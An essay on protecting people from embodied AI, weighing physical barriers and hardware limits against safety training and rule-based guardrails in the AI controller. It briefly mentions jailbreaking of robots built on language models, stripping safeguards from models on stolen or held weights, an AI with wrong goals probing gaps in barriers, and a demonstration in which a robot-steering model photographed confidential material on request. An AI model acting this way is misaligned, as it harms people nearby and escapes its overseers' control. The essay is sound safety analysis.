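# Environmental Hardening and Agent-Level Safeguards Against the Risks of Embodied AI

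## Where a defence against a dangerous machine can be placed

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone or a household robot. Because these machines have mass and move, an error or attack that would only spoil a document on a laptop can break a pedestrian's leg. People can try to prevent such injuries by hardening the surroundings with posts, nets, fences and road layouts, by building protections into the AI, or by limiting the machine's speed and force regardless of the commands it receives. Much of the disagreement over which to favour is about how far each relies on the AI behaving well.

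Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term "embodied AI" for systems that run a closed loop in which they perceive, reason, act and sense the results of their actions. This excludes a factory arm that repeats one programmed path. The boundary is not sharp, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the name is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from older robotics. This section uses the neutral term "controller" for whatever decides the machine's movements, whether a human, a conventional program or an AI model.

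### From sensing to movement

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from sensor to movement into layers. Perception turns camera images, laser-scanner readings and sound into a representation of the surroundings. A reasoning layer combines this with the machine's instructions to choose a goal. Planning and control then plans a motion and sends signals to the motors. The motion changes the physical environment, which often has people in it, and the sensors read that environment again. For example, a robot clearing a table detects a glass, selects the sink as the destination, plans the path of its arm and closes its gripper, adjusting as the glass shifts. Some newer machines merge several of these steps in a robot foundation model, a large general-purpose model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, much as a chatbot produces its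 next word.

Errors can grow from one layer to the next. Ma and colleagues point out that the layers rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are, so a machine may move fast on a doubtful detection when it should have slowed down or looked again. The same action can also be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. For example, a grip that suits a steel pan will shatter a wine glass. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before the machine carries it out, cannot be enough.

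A check on the AI's decision has to account for whatever may go wrong between the decision and the machine's physical action, whereas a wall only has to withstand an object of a certain mass moving at a certain speed. The drawback of a wall is that it blocks vehicles with a legitimate purpose, such as ambulances, as well as getaway cars.

### Five threats

Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental. Choosing a defence requires finer categories, because cases differ in which people and which parts of the system the defender can still trust.

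1. Accident. Nobody intends harm, but the controller misjudges or a part breaks. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and of a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while freeing itself.
2. Misuse by the owner. The person entitled to command the machine uses it to hurt someone. Training an AI to refuse may not settle the matter, since researchers have shown that commercial robots running on language models inherit those models' weakness to "jailbreaking", in which a user gets round the safety rules.
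3. Hijack. Somebody takes control of the machine away from its rightful operator. The owner and the manufacturer may both have behaved impeccably.
4. An AI with the wrong goals. The hardware works and no outsider has interfered, but the AI pursues something that its makers did not intend. Perlo and colleagues file misspecified goals under accidental harm. The case deserves a place of its own because a broken brake does not look for a way round an obstacle, and a capable system pursuing a bad goal might.
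5. A machine built to do harm. AI-controlled drones designed to kill already exist. Their builder is the adversary, so nobody ever installed a safeguard.

Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which deals with random faults, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that in embodied AI, faults and attacks often have the same consequences. For example, a car's laser scanner may miss an obstacle because of an attacker's interference or a chance reflection, and either can cause the same collision.

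### Three places and a sorting question

Environmental hardening means physical or infrastructure defences outside the machine that work regardless of what controls it. A machine limit is a cap on force, speed, reach or function, set in hardware or safety-rated circuits that the AI cannot change. An agent-level safeguard is a protection in the AI controller or its software, such as safety training, written rules or a guardrail. A guardrail is a separate check on the AI's inputs, plans or intended actions before the machine acts.

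Injury researchers have long used a similar division. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017) describes the Haddon matrix, a table with columns for human, equipment and environment, and rows for the time before, during and after an injury. The driver of an ordinary car belongs in the human column, but the controller of a driverless car is part of the equipment. A single equipment column would therefore not distinguish a speed cap in the motor circuit from a speed rule in the software.

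Most defences can be sorted by asking whether they would still work if a hostile controller replaced the present one. The hostile controller can ignore any message and send any command that the machine's electronics accept, but it cannot rewire the machine. A stricter test assumes that the adversary also supplies the machine. The answers below follow from how each device works.

| Defence | Place | Hostile controller, same machine | Adversary's own machine |
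|---|---|---|---|
| Bollard | Surroundings | Works, up to the weight and speed it can stop | Works, within the same limits |
| Net | Surroundings | Works on machines it can catch or keep out | Works, within the same limits |
| Radio jammer | Surroundings | Works only while the machine needs the signal | Fails if the builder did without the signal |
| Digital no-go zone | Map or signal outside, compliance inside | Fails | Fails |
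| Speed cap in hardware | Machine | Works | Fails, because the builder leaves it out |
| Emergency stop | Machine | Works if it cuts power directly and someone can reach it | Fails |
| Plan checker | AI controller | Fails if the new controller can bypass it | Fails |
| Safety training | AI controller | Fails, because it went with the old controller | Fails |

A jammer sits outside the machine and works without the machine's cooperation, but it is a weaker kind of hardening than a net because a self-sufficient drone may not depend on the outside signals it blocks. An emergency stop that only sends a request to the software belongs in the same category as a plan checker. Even a properly wired stop must leave the machine in a safe state, the condition it should fall back to when something goes wrong, and switching off the motors does not do that for a drone in flight. A plan checker that runs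 on separate, protected electronics and can veto a movement starts to resemble a machine limit.

The test covers only hostile control, so a defence marked "fails" in the table may still be useful against other risks. Safety training, for example, may prevent accidents in thousands of places where nobody will install a bollard.

### Why a digital no-go zone is not hardening

The digital no-go zone is the row most likely to mislead, because it protects a fixed site and looks like a fence on a map, but the machine itself enforces it. The best-documented example is the system that DJI, the Chinese drone maker, introduced in 2013. The protected airport or prison contributed only its coordinates. As Fortune (2015) described it, the drone used its built-in GPS to compare its position with a map of forbidden areas, and by default would not take off in them or fly into them. Users with verified accounts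 could unlock some of the zones.

In January 2025 DJI (2025) turned its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app alerts the pilot but no longer stops the flight. This removed a barrier around airports without changing anything at the airports themselves. Operators received the change by connecting the app to the internet and tapping "Update". DJI had made the same change in several European countries in 2024, and in November 2025 DJI (2025) began reclassifying all the remaining zones worldwide.

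DJI justified the change by saying that its maps did not always match official data and that waiting for a manual unlock delayed legitimate flights, including those of rescue services. It added that regulators had never required such fencing and that the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that the system contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The article also mentions a small DJI drone that damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, but that collision happened the week before the change, so the change did not cause it.

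Schulman and his former employer can both be right. A digital no-go zone can prevent a careless pilot from straying towards a runway, which is an accident in the sense used above, but it does not protect against a pilot whose drone lacks the feature or has it switched off. This kind of protection is called cooperative infrastructure, meaning signals from outside the machine that protect only if the machine obeys them.

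A legal boundary has the same gap. In May 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2026), proposed a process by which certain fixed sites, including power plants, dams and state prisons, could obtain a drone flight restriction. The restriction would generally reach from the ground to 400 feet within the property line. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls it a "virtual no trespassing sign". The site would need equipment to receive Remote ID, the identifying signal that drones broadcast, and trespassing pilots could face civil or criminal penalties. This would help police tell lawful visitors from suspicious ones, and the penalties may deter some owners from misuse. But a hostile operator can keep the drone's transmitter off, and the proposed text states that a restriction "would not independently create a physical boundary", as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA publishes proposed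 rule for protecting critical infrastructure from rogue drones* reports.

### Injury as energy

The idea of protecting people without relying on whoever is in control is much older than embodied AI. William Haddon, a physician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued that public health should treat injuries as it treats infections, by identifying the agent that does the damage. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) identify mechanical energy as the agent in most injuries involving vehicles, falls and weapons. It causes harm when it reaches the body in amounts or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Their evidence includes the case of John Stapp, a researcher who, properly restrained, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about twenty times gravity.

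For a moving machine the quantity in question is its kinetic energy,

E = ½mv²,

where m is mass and v is speed. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 145,000 joules. A 250-gram drone at roughly the same speed carries about 25. Halving the speed of either cuts its energy to a quarter. The formula has no term for who is steering, or why.

Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, listed the points at which one can interrupt the harm. As *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* summarises them, one can:

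- eliminate the hazard, or reduce its amount;
- prevent its release, or change the rate at which it spreads and where it goes;
- separate it from people in space or time, or with a barrier;
- alter its basic qualities;
- make people more resistant to damage;
- counter the damage done, then stabilise, heal and rehabilitate the injured.

For a delivery robot, the defence might be to use no robot at all, choose a lighter one, fit a brake that engages when power fails, pad the front, give the robot a separate lane or put a kerb beside the footpath.

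The list does not by itself favour changing the surroundings over changing the AI, since an AI that keeps its distance from pedestrians also separates energy from people. Baker and Haddon list both stoplights and barriers as means of separation, although a stoplight works only on drivers who stop. They also prefer "passive" protection, which requires no cooperation from the individual, to "active" protection, which does, and this preference is more relevant to the sorting question. They report that a television campaign for safety belts did not increase belt use, and that almost half the drivers went without belts even in cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants had completed a sequence with them. An airbag requires no action from the occupant. They add that steel barriers beside a highway can save lives whether the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the brakes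 have failed.

Protection can be passive without being hardening. DJI's old no-fly zones required no effort from the pilot, but they depended entirely on the drone to enforce them. With embodied AI, it is uncertain whether the machine will comply with such limits.

Baker and Haddon also warn against choosing countermeasures according to how much each cause contributes. Even if psychology explains many crashes, screening drivers' psychology may be a poor way to save lives. By the same reasoning, a faulty AI model may cause a danger without being the best place to stop it. This is a strong argument against assuming that AI problems must have AI solutions, but the most effective measure still has to be determined case by case.

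The energy account also fits a drunk driver better than a hijacker or an AI with the wrong goals, because the latter two may search for the gap between two posts. A barrier sized to a machine's weight and speed also does not address harm from other sources of energy, such as explosives carried by a small drone or a gas ring that a household robot leaves burning.

### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety guidance ranks protections by a similar preference. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, has five levels, ordered from generally most to least effective. Elimination removes the hazard, and substitution replaces it with something safer. Engineering controls, such as protective barriers and changes to equipment, keep the hazard from reaching the worker. Administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and limits on access,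 come fourth, and protective equipment, such as helmets and gloves, comes last. The top three rank higher because they work without much human interaction. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, which is close to requiring that they keep working under a hostile controller.

In embodied AI, bollards and hardware speed caps are engineering controls. Safety training and written rules for an AI look more like administrative controls, because they work by shaping behaviour. This is only an analogy, since NIOSH's ranking reflects experience with human workers, who tire and forget. A trained model may follow its rules more consistently than they do, or break them in ways no worker would. NIOSH also wants engineering controls not to make the work harder. A fence around a welding robot can meet that condition, but a fence around a robot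 that helps people out of bed would stop it from doing its job.

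## The case for hardening the surroundings

Street-safety campaigners, counter-terrorism officials and some AI policy researchers all recommend, for different reasons, putting defences where the damage would happen. Most of them were thinking about drunk drivers, car attacks and chatbots rather than robots, and some of their arguments apply to embodied AI better than others.

### One barrier for many causes

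CISA's *Vehicle Incident Prevention and Mitigation Security Guide* (2024), a handbook from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers both terrorist attacks and drivers who lose consciousness at the wheel. It says the results can be devastating "regardless of tactics or intent". Accidents are far more common than attacks. CISA counted 111 intentional rammings in the United States between 2000 and 2022, excluding road rage and attacks on guarded sites. The Storefront Safety Council, which records vehicles hitting shops and other buildings, gave CISA data on 23,922 untargeted incidents from 2013 to 2022. The Council may have captured only one incident in every 12, and CISA puts the actual number at more than 100 a day. Most are unintentional, and driving under the influence is the leading cause. Posts that a town buys out of fear of terrorism will therefore mainly stop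 drunk and confused drivers. CISA applies the same reasoning to driverless vehicles, recommending "dual-use" measures that work whether or not anyone is driving.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this argument assumes. Suppose that each year r₁ vehicles head for a crowded entrance because of drunk driving, r₂ because of software faults and r₃ because of hijacking. A barrier that stops a share b of them lets through

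(1 − b)(r₁ + r₂ + r₃).

In a hypothetical case, 100 vehicles head towards a protected site, 60 because of drunk driving and the other 30 and 10 because of two other causes. A barrier that stops nine in ten would let 10 through, while eliminating drunk driving without a barrier would let 40 through. The defender would not need to know the mix of causes to get the better result from the barrier.

The formula assumes that b is the same for every cause. If the hijackers study the site and always find the gap, all ten of theirs get through along with nine of the others, for a total of 19. So a barrier works equally well against all controllers only if none of them plan around it. It may still help against a hijacker or a capable AI with the wrong goals, but its record against drunk drivers is a poor guide to how much.

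### No need to read intentions

During the US protests of 2020, an unusually high number of vehicles hit demonstrators, and analysts often struggled to establish why. Some drivers acted out of malice, while others panicked when a crowd surrounded them. CISA advises organisers to have roads closed, or to gather in parks and other places that traffic cannot enter. This protects a crowd from both kinds of driver without anyone having to tell them apart in time.

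Automation makes it harder to tell dangerous vehicles from harmless ones. Guards at an event can watch for a driver who behaves strangely, but CISA points out that someone using a driverless vehicle as a weapon may be miles away. If the AI itself has the wrong goal, there may be no guilty person to find. Even its makers might need weeks to work out what goal it was pursuing, while a pedestrian has only seconds to react.

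### Controllers that ignore the rules

Streetsblog SF's *Tesla Autopilot Proves Plastic is Not Protection* (2022) presents the cycling campaigners' case for hardening. A Tesla employee had posted a video of a self-steering car running down the plastic posts that marked a bicycle lane in San Jose, and Streetsblog mainly criticized the posts. It argues that plastic only reminds drivers to keep out, which works if they are paying attention or, in the case of software, are "properly-coded", while concrete stops texting drivers, drunk drivers and faulty autopilots. A passenger in another such video says that one software upgrade can make thousands of people drive more safely, and Streetsblog replies that a buggy upgrade could kill thousands.

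A plastic post is physical, but like a digital no-go zone, it works only if the controller follows the rule it marks. The point about upgrades is also persuasive, because one faulty update can reach every car in a fleet overnight, whereas a badly installed bollard in San Jose does not weaken those in Oakland.

### Tests that outlast a software update

Manufacturers can crash-test a barrier by driving a vehicle of known weight into it at a known speed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, names published standards for such tests, including ASTM F2656 and ISO 22343, and warns that decorative or uncertified posts "can fail catastrophically". No comparable test exists for a general-purpose robot. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, writes that no factory bench-test can predict what a model trained on internet data will decide when it meets an unfamiliar object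 in a cluttered room. Even a good test result for an AI applies only to the version tested, which the maker may replace the following month.

A software update cannot change the strength of a steel post, but it could let a car accelerate harder and perhaps hit the barrier above the speed for which engineers rated it. The crash-test result therefore applies only while its assumptions about vehicle weight and speed hold. Crash tests also don't assess the gaps on either side of a barrier. According to CISA, barriers at some of the 2020 protests stood in the wrong places and cars drove around them.

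### The argument about AI in general

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known general argument for defences outside the AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Better training would not remove the problem, because the criminal need not trick the model into breaking any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly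 be placed where the attack reaches its target, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

This reasoning fits a delivery vehicle rather well. A van delivering a bomb may drive lawfully all the way, and its controller cannot refuse the job without information about the cargo.

But an attacker can hide far less from a machine that has to see in order to move. A driverless car needs to detect pedestrians to get down the street, so when someone orders it into a crowd, the crowd is visible to its cameras. A refusal built into the controller can then be based on good information, which the email-writing model never had. Physical defenses are also more expensive to extend, because each bollard protects only one entrance, while an email filter can protect millions of inboxes at little extra cost.

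A protection can be outside the model without being outside the machine, as with a speed cap in a car's motor circuit or a guardrail that checks the model's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies monitor how customers use their models and look for abuse afterwards. Their argument therefore counts against relying on the model alone, but it does not favour hardening the surroundings over other protections outside the model. They also limit it mainly to misuse and say that it applies "less strongly" to accidents. It offers little guidance on an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of their points but objects to the blanket conclusion, arguing that some protections do make sense at the model level and that the level should be chosen case by case.

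### Adapting society to AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make this case more systematically in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from AI capabilities without changing which capabilities exist or who gets them. Adaptation can interrupt the chain of events at three points. They illustrate these with phishing, so the last column of this table extends their scheme to vehicles, which they do not discuss.

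| Type of adaptation | Phishing | A vehicle near a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Hide staff contact details | Close the street to traffic, prosecute misuse |
| Defence reduces the first harm once the harmful use occurs | Train staff to spot false emails | Put bollards in front of the crowd |
| Remedy limits the damage after the first harm | Plant misleading documents among the stolen ones | Provide trauma care and compensation |

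Bernardi and colleagues' examples of avoidance include limiting an AI's access to "key actuators", meaning whatever it needs to complete the intended action. They do not mean motors in particular, but for embodied AI the phrase can be taken literally, as when an AI cannot crash a vehicle because it has no access to the brakes and steering.

They want adaptation because they expect controls on AI models themselves to weaken. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations build capable models, some will release them without safeguards. Small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from a model whose files they hold, and thieves can steal a model even if its owner guards it. Robots that run on such models have the same weaknesses, but a physical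 barrier such as a bollard works equally well against a robot whose safety training has been removed.

The argument from falling costs is weaker for the machines themselves. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, but a car or a humanoid robot has to come from a factory, and regulators can inspect factories. Control at the source may therefore remain practical for heavy machines long after it fails for software. Small drones are an exception, because people can assemble them from ordinary parts.

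Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a complement to safer AI. Their third worked example is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and the defences they list for it include human approval of high-stakes decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also list heavy investment in making AI systems act according to human wishes, which in embodied AI would be an agent-level safeguard, but they list no physical barriers. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. This warning applies especially to physical barriers because they are slow to build.

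### Driverless metros

Urban railways have the longest record of carrying people without a driver. Kobe, in Japan, opened its fully automated Port Island Line in February 1981, and Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro in April 1983. The Lille network now has 60 stations and carried about 99 million passengers in 2011. Conventional programs control its trains, and did so decades before any computer could reliably recognise a pedestrian.

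They could manage because the surroundings had removed most of the task. A driverless taxi must steer, identify what is around it, predict what each cyclist and child will do next, and decide who goes first. On a sealed line, the track steers the train. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out cars and pedestrians, so the platform edge is the main place where people stand within reach of a moving train. Platform screen doors wall off that edge and open only when a train is stopped behind them. The controller still has to hold a safe speed, keep its distance from the train ahead, line up the train doors with the platform doors, and avoid closing them on anyone, but none of these tasks requires it to guess what people intend to do.

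The sealed line protects people on the platform and in the streets outside from a badly driven train, but a hostile controller could still harm the passengers by taking a curve too fast or running into another train. Railways guard against that with separate train-protection equipment, which applies the brakes whatever the driving program commands. This equipment is closer to a machine limit than to hardening, so even this favourite precedent combines the two.

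Platform doors are part wall and part cooperative infrastructure. When closed, they hold people back on their own, but they have to open in step with the train's doors. A Government of Japan (2024) article on Tokyo's Toei Subway explains that this normally means fitting sensors to every train. On the Asakusa Line, which five railway companies share, the expense made it hard for them to agree to install platform doors.

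### What platform doors did in Hong Kong

The best evidence on platform doors comes from a natural experiment in Hong Kong. Between 2002 and 2005, the Mass Transit Railway (MTR) fitted them at its 30 underground stations, mainly to stop cooled air escaping into the tunnels. Eight elevated MTR stations remained without doors, as did the 22 stations of a second operator, the Kowloon-Canton Railway (KCR). *An economic evaluation of setting up physical barriers in railway stations* (Law and Yip, 2011) compared the five years before 2002 with the five years after it, using the operators' incident records and checking deaths against the coroner's files.

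| People falling onto the track | MTR, 1997–2001 | MTR, 2003–2007 | KCR, 1997–2001 | KCR, 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 131 | 42 | 22 | 27 |
| Suicidal, fatal | 38 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Suicidal, not fatal | 33 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| All | 202 | 67 | 46 | 54 |

After adjustment for age and sex, the MTR's fall was 68.8 per cent, far more than chance would explain. The MTR figures include its open elevated stations and the years when the work was unfinished, so the remaining 67 cases do not show that people got past the doors. The study was not a randomised trial, and underground stations differ from elevated ones in ways that could affect the result. Still, the KCR figures make it unlikely that a general change in Hong Kong explains the drop.

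Studies elsewhere support this. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides* (2016) used ten years of monthly records from 121 stations in the Seoul area and found that doors cut suicide deaths by 89 per cent, with a plausible range of 57 to 97 per cent. Full-height doors eliminated these deaths, while doors that stopped short of the ceiling prevented fewer. Even so, *Assessing the potential of half-height platform screen doors to prevent personal injury* (2025) estimated that half-height doors reduced platform accidents in greater Tokyo by 93.1 per cent.

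These results support the claim that a barrier can work without anyone reading intentions, because the same doors reduced both accidents and suicides. They are much weaker evidence that barriers would stop hostile machines. In these cases a person entered the path of a train, and a screen strong enough to hold back a passenger would not stop a derailed carriage.

### Whether the harm moves elsewhere

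A barrier achieves little if it only sends people to the next station. In Hong Kong, casualties fell by 135 on the MTR and rose by eight on the unprotected KCR, an increase well within the range of chance. Even if all eight had moved from the MTR, they would offset only about 6 per cent of the reduction.

A Swedish trial had a more worrying result. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) describes how the authorities put a one-metre fence between the tracks at one of seven stations on a line. Suicides fell by 62.5 per cent at that station but rose by 162 per cent at the others. Belur and colleagues doubt that such a low fence was a serious deterrent. Pooled results from more studies are less worrying. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found that restricting access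 cut suicides at the protected places by about 91 per cent, with no clear change at others. For nearby places of the same type, the estimated rate afterwards was 0.99 times the earlier one, but the range was 0.72 to 1.38, so a moderate shift could have been missed. Most of the studies concerned bridges and cliffs, only three concerned trains, and an earlier analysis by the same group had found some increase elsewhere.

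This reassurance does not extend to attackers. A person in a suicidal crisis may be drawn to one particular place, and the crisis may pass, but somebody who wants to drive a hijacked car into a crowd can look for one with no posts in front of it. Protecting one station should hardly shift accidents to others, because a passenger who faints does not choose where to do so. Displacement is therefore a serious worry for exactly the threats that involve planning.

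### Can anything but a metro be sealed?

Critics can accept the Hong Kong figures and still deny that metros are a model for robots. Builders made metros safe by keeping almost everything out of the train's way, but robots are useful because they go where people are. Barez writes that one cannot build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour "emerges in real time". The history of railways gives this objection some support. More than forty years after Kobe, fully automatic trains on ordinary main lines, which have mixed traffic and open track, are still largely at the research stage.

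Sealing platforms also takes time and lengthens journeys. China Daily (2023) reported a complaint that platform doors on Hong Kong's East Rail Line were more than ten years late. *Research On Train Operation Stability By The Installation Of Platform Doors* (Adachi, Harata and colleagues, 2016) found that trains in Tokyo had to stop longer at stations with doors, which made journeys longer.

Defenders of hardening can reply that it need not be complete to be useful. Most of the railway network in the Australian state of Victoria has no fence, yet *The effectiveness of installing trackside fencing in preventing railway suicides* (2023) found 57 per cent fewer suicides where the operator had fenced a stretch of at least 100 metres. The MTR obtained its results while leaving eight stations open. A concrete kerb beside a cycle lane removes one way that any driver or driving program on that road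 could kill a cyclist, even if the rest of the city is unchanged. Barez's own article opens with a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has, on a pre-mapped course and in a lane of its own.

I find the reply convincing for places where fast machines meet crowds along an edge that planners can identify in advance, such as a platform, a kerb or the front of a market.

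Hardening the surroundings protects people much less in a kitchen or a hospital ward, where the robot has to come within arm's length of the person it is helping. For those rooms, Barez proposes protection that does not "depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. Like the advocates of hardening, he distrusts the controller, but he would build most of the defence into the robot.

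## The case for safeguards inside the AI

People who want protections in the controller argue that a machine that goes nearly everywhere and handles nearly anything needs some protection that goes with it and takes account of what it is doing. They point out that a kerb beside a cycle lane doesn't protect a cyclist on the next street, and that no kerb or fence can stop a household robot from serving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy.

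### What a safeguard in the controller can do

A rule in a delivery robot's controller applies at every doorstep the robot visits. The maker can copy that rule to the next ten thousand robots at almost no cost, but any mistake in the rule is copied to them too.

A controller can also keep a machine from acting, whereas a barrier has to absorb the energy of a machine already in motion. This matters most when the harm involves no collision. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef told to leave the kitchen while the stove is still on. Even a perfectly placed barrier would not help, because the robot leaves without touching anyone.

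The third argument is that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on context, which a speed cap or a wall cannot detect. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The robot's arm may make the same movement both times. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Pappas says robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous". Sermanet and colleagues make the same point with the example of a chainsaw, which a demolition robot may properly use on a table leg but a robot butler may not.

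The controller can judge context only from what its sensors and instructions reveal. Chest compressions that may break ribs are justified when a person's heart has stopped, but the same force would be an assault on someone who was asleep. Sermanet and colleagues concede that no set of rules will help a robot that has no reliable evidence of what is in its parcel, as with the van carrying a hidden bomb.

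These arguments apply best to accidents and to misuse by the owner, where the original controller is still in charge. They apply less well to an AI with the wrong goals, because the training meant to prevent those goals may have failed. Even then, a separate guardrail could still catch the resulting plan.

### Action safety and decision safety

Action safety concerns the movement itself, such as whether the robot collides with people, presses too hard or bends a joint past its limit. Decision safety concerns whether the action is right for its setting. A robot that gently sets a soft toy on a hot stove meets the standard for action safety but not for decision safety. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) uses this division and adds a third, human-centred dimension, which includes whether people nearby can predict what the robot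 will do.

Action safety has the longer history. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines physical safety as avoiding unsafe physical states of the robot and its environment. Once engineers can specify those states, they can use mathematical methods to avoid them. These methods give strong assurances, and engineers have used them on driverless cars, drones, four-legged robots and spacecraft.

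Some researchers conclude that current safety work focuses on the wrong layer. In their view, engineers already know how to stop a robot arm from bumping into people, but almost nothing checks the decisions of the foundation model that commands the arm. The first claim overstates what existing methods can do, because they rely on the robot's estimate of where people are, which may come from the same fallible AI. The second claim was more accurate a few years ago. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) provides 1,632 test tasks on recognising hazards and responding to them, along with 40,000 examples for safety training. But tests only measure bad decisions, and far fewer projects have built systems that block them.

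The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, argues in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that the field is severely underfunded. It counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building robot foundation models and humanoids, and says that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". The Institute is itself asking for donations, and some safety funding does exist. The Pennsylvania group has had grants from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and from the National Science Foundation, and Google DeepMind funds its own robot safety research. Still, nobody has produced a safety budget close to $18.7 billion.

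The Institute argues that the market will fix some failures but not others. Published robot models typically complete 80 to 90 per cent of their tasks in controlled tests. A robot that fails one time in five will not sell, so developers have a strong incentive to reduce ordinary clumsiness. The Institute worries instead about models that do well in tests and then cause harm in a situation nobody tested. It considers this problem tractable because researchers have already applied some tools from chatbots and classical control theory to robots.

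One of its points counts against relying on safeguards in the AI. Chatbot companies run their models on their own secured servers, which helps them prevent harmful use. But there is good reason to run a robot's model on the robot itself, since a delay or a lost connection could be dangerous. Anyone who has the robot then also has the model and can try to remove its safeguards.

### Safety training

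Developers usually build a robot foundation model in stages, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain. They first train a network on images and text from the internet, which gives it general knowledge such as what a kettle looks like. Then they fine-tune it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's remote control, with a written instruction attached to each recording. This second stage is imitation, and it adjusts the model to minimise

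L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ].

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to action aₜ at time t, given everything it has observed so far (o≤ₜ) and the instruction l. The model scores badly when it gives a low probability to the demonstrator's action. The formula has no term for harm, so at this stage the model learns to be only as careful as the demonstrators were, and it learns nothing from the recordings about hazards that don't appear in them.

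Safety training adds examples in which the hazard is the point. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, did this with a Google DeepMind model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, in four steps:

1. They generated 200 pictures, each paired with a physical limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms. Human raters marked the objects that broke the limit.
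2. They wrote out a model line of reasoning for each picture. It lists every object, labels each one as allowed or forbidden, and then points only to the allowed ones.
3. They trained the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer.
4. They let the model practise by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a penalty whenever it pointed at a forbidden object.

After training on only 200 examples, the model broke the limits less often than any of the major models in the comparison. Its reasoning became about half as long, and its general accuracy at pointing did not measurably change. But this model answers questions about a scene, and a different model moves the motors. The experiment shows that a robot's planner can learn which objects to leave alone, but it does not show whether the arm will then avoid them.

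An earlier attempt showed less benefit. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that after Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini Robotics-ER models on safety questions of this kind, they scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company's general-purpose model.

Good behaviour learned in text may also fail to carry over when a model controls a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude was steering a robot. Claude refuses to output a user's secrets in text, but on request it used the robot's camera to photograph confidential material and handed over the photograph. Many robot foundation models, unlike chatbots, have a separate component that generates movements. The Institute infers that developers will have to train and test safeguards on robot tasks, which costs far more than doing so with text.

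### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place ahead of each request to the model. The idea comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing a human to come to harm. Roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building in these laws said it was impossible because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, but developers still face the harder problem of deciding what the rules should be.

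Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generated their rules from images of ordinary scenes filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. A language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it. The language model then described several possible situations, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and drafted rules to exclude the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The software combined thousands of rules by going through them one at a time and keeping a new rule only if it did not repeat an earlier one or introduce an ethical conflict.

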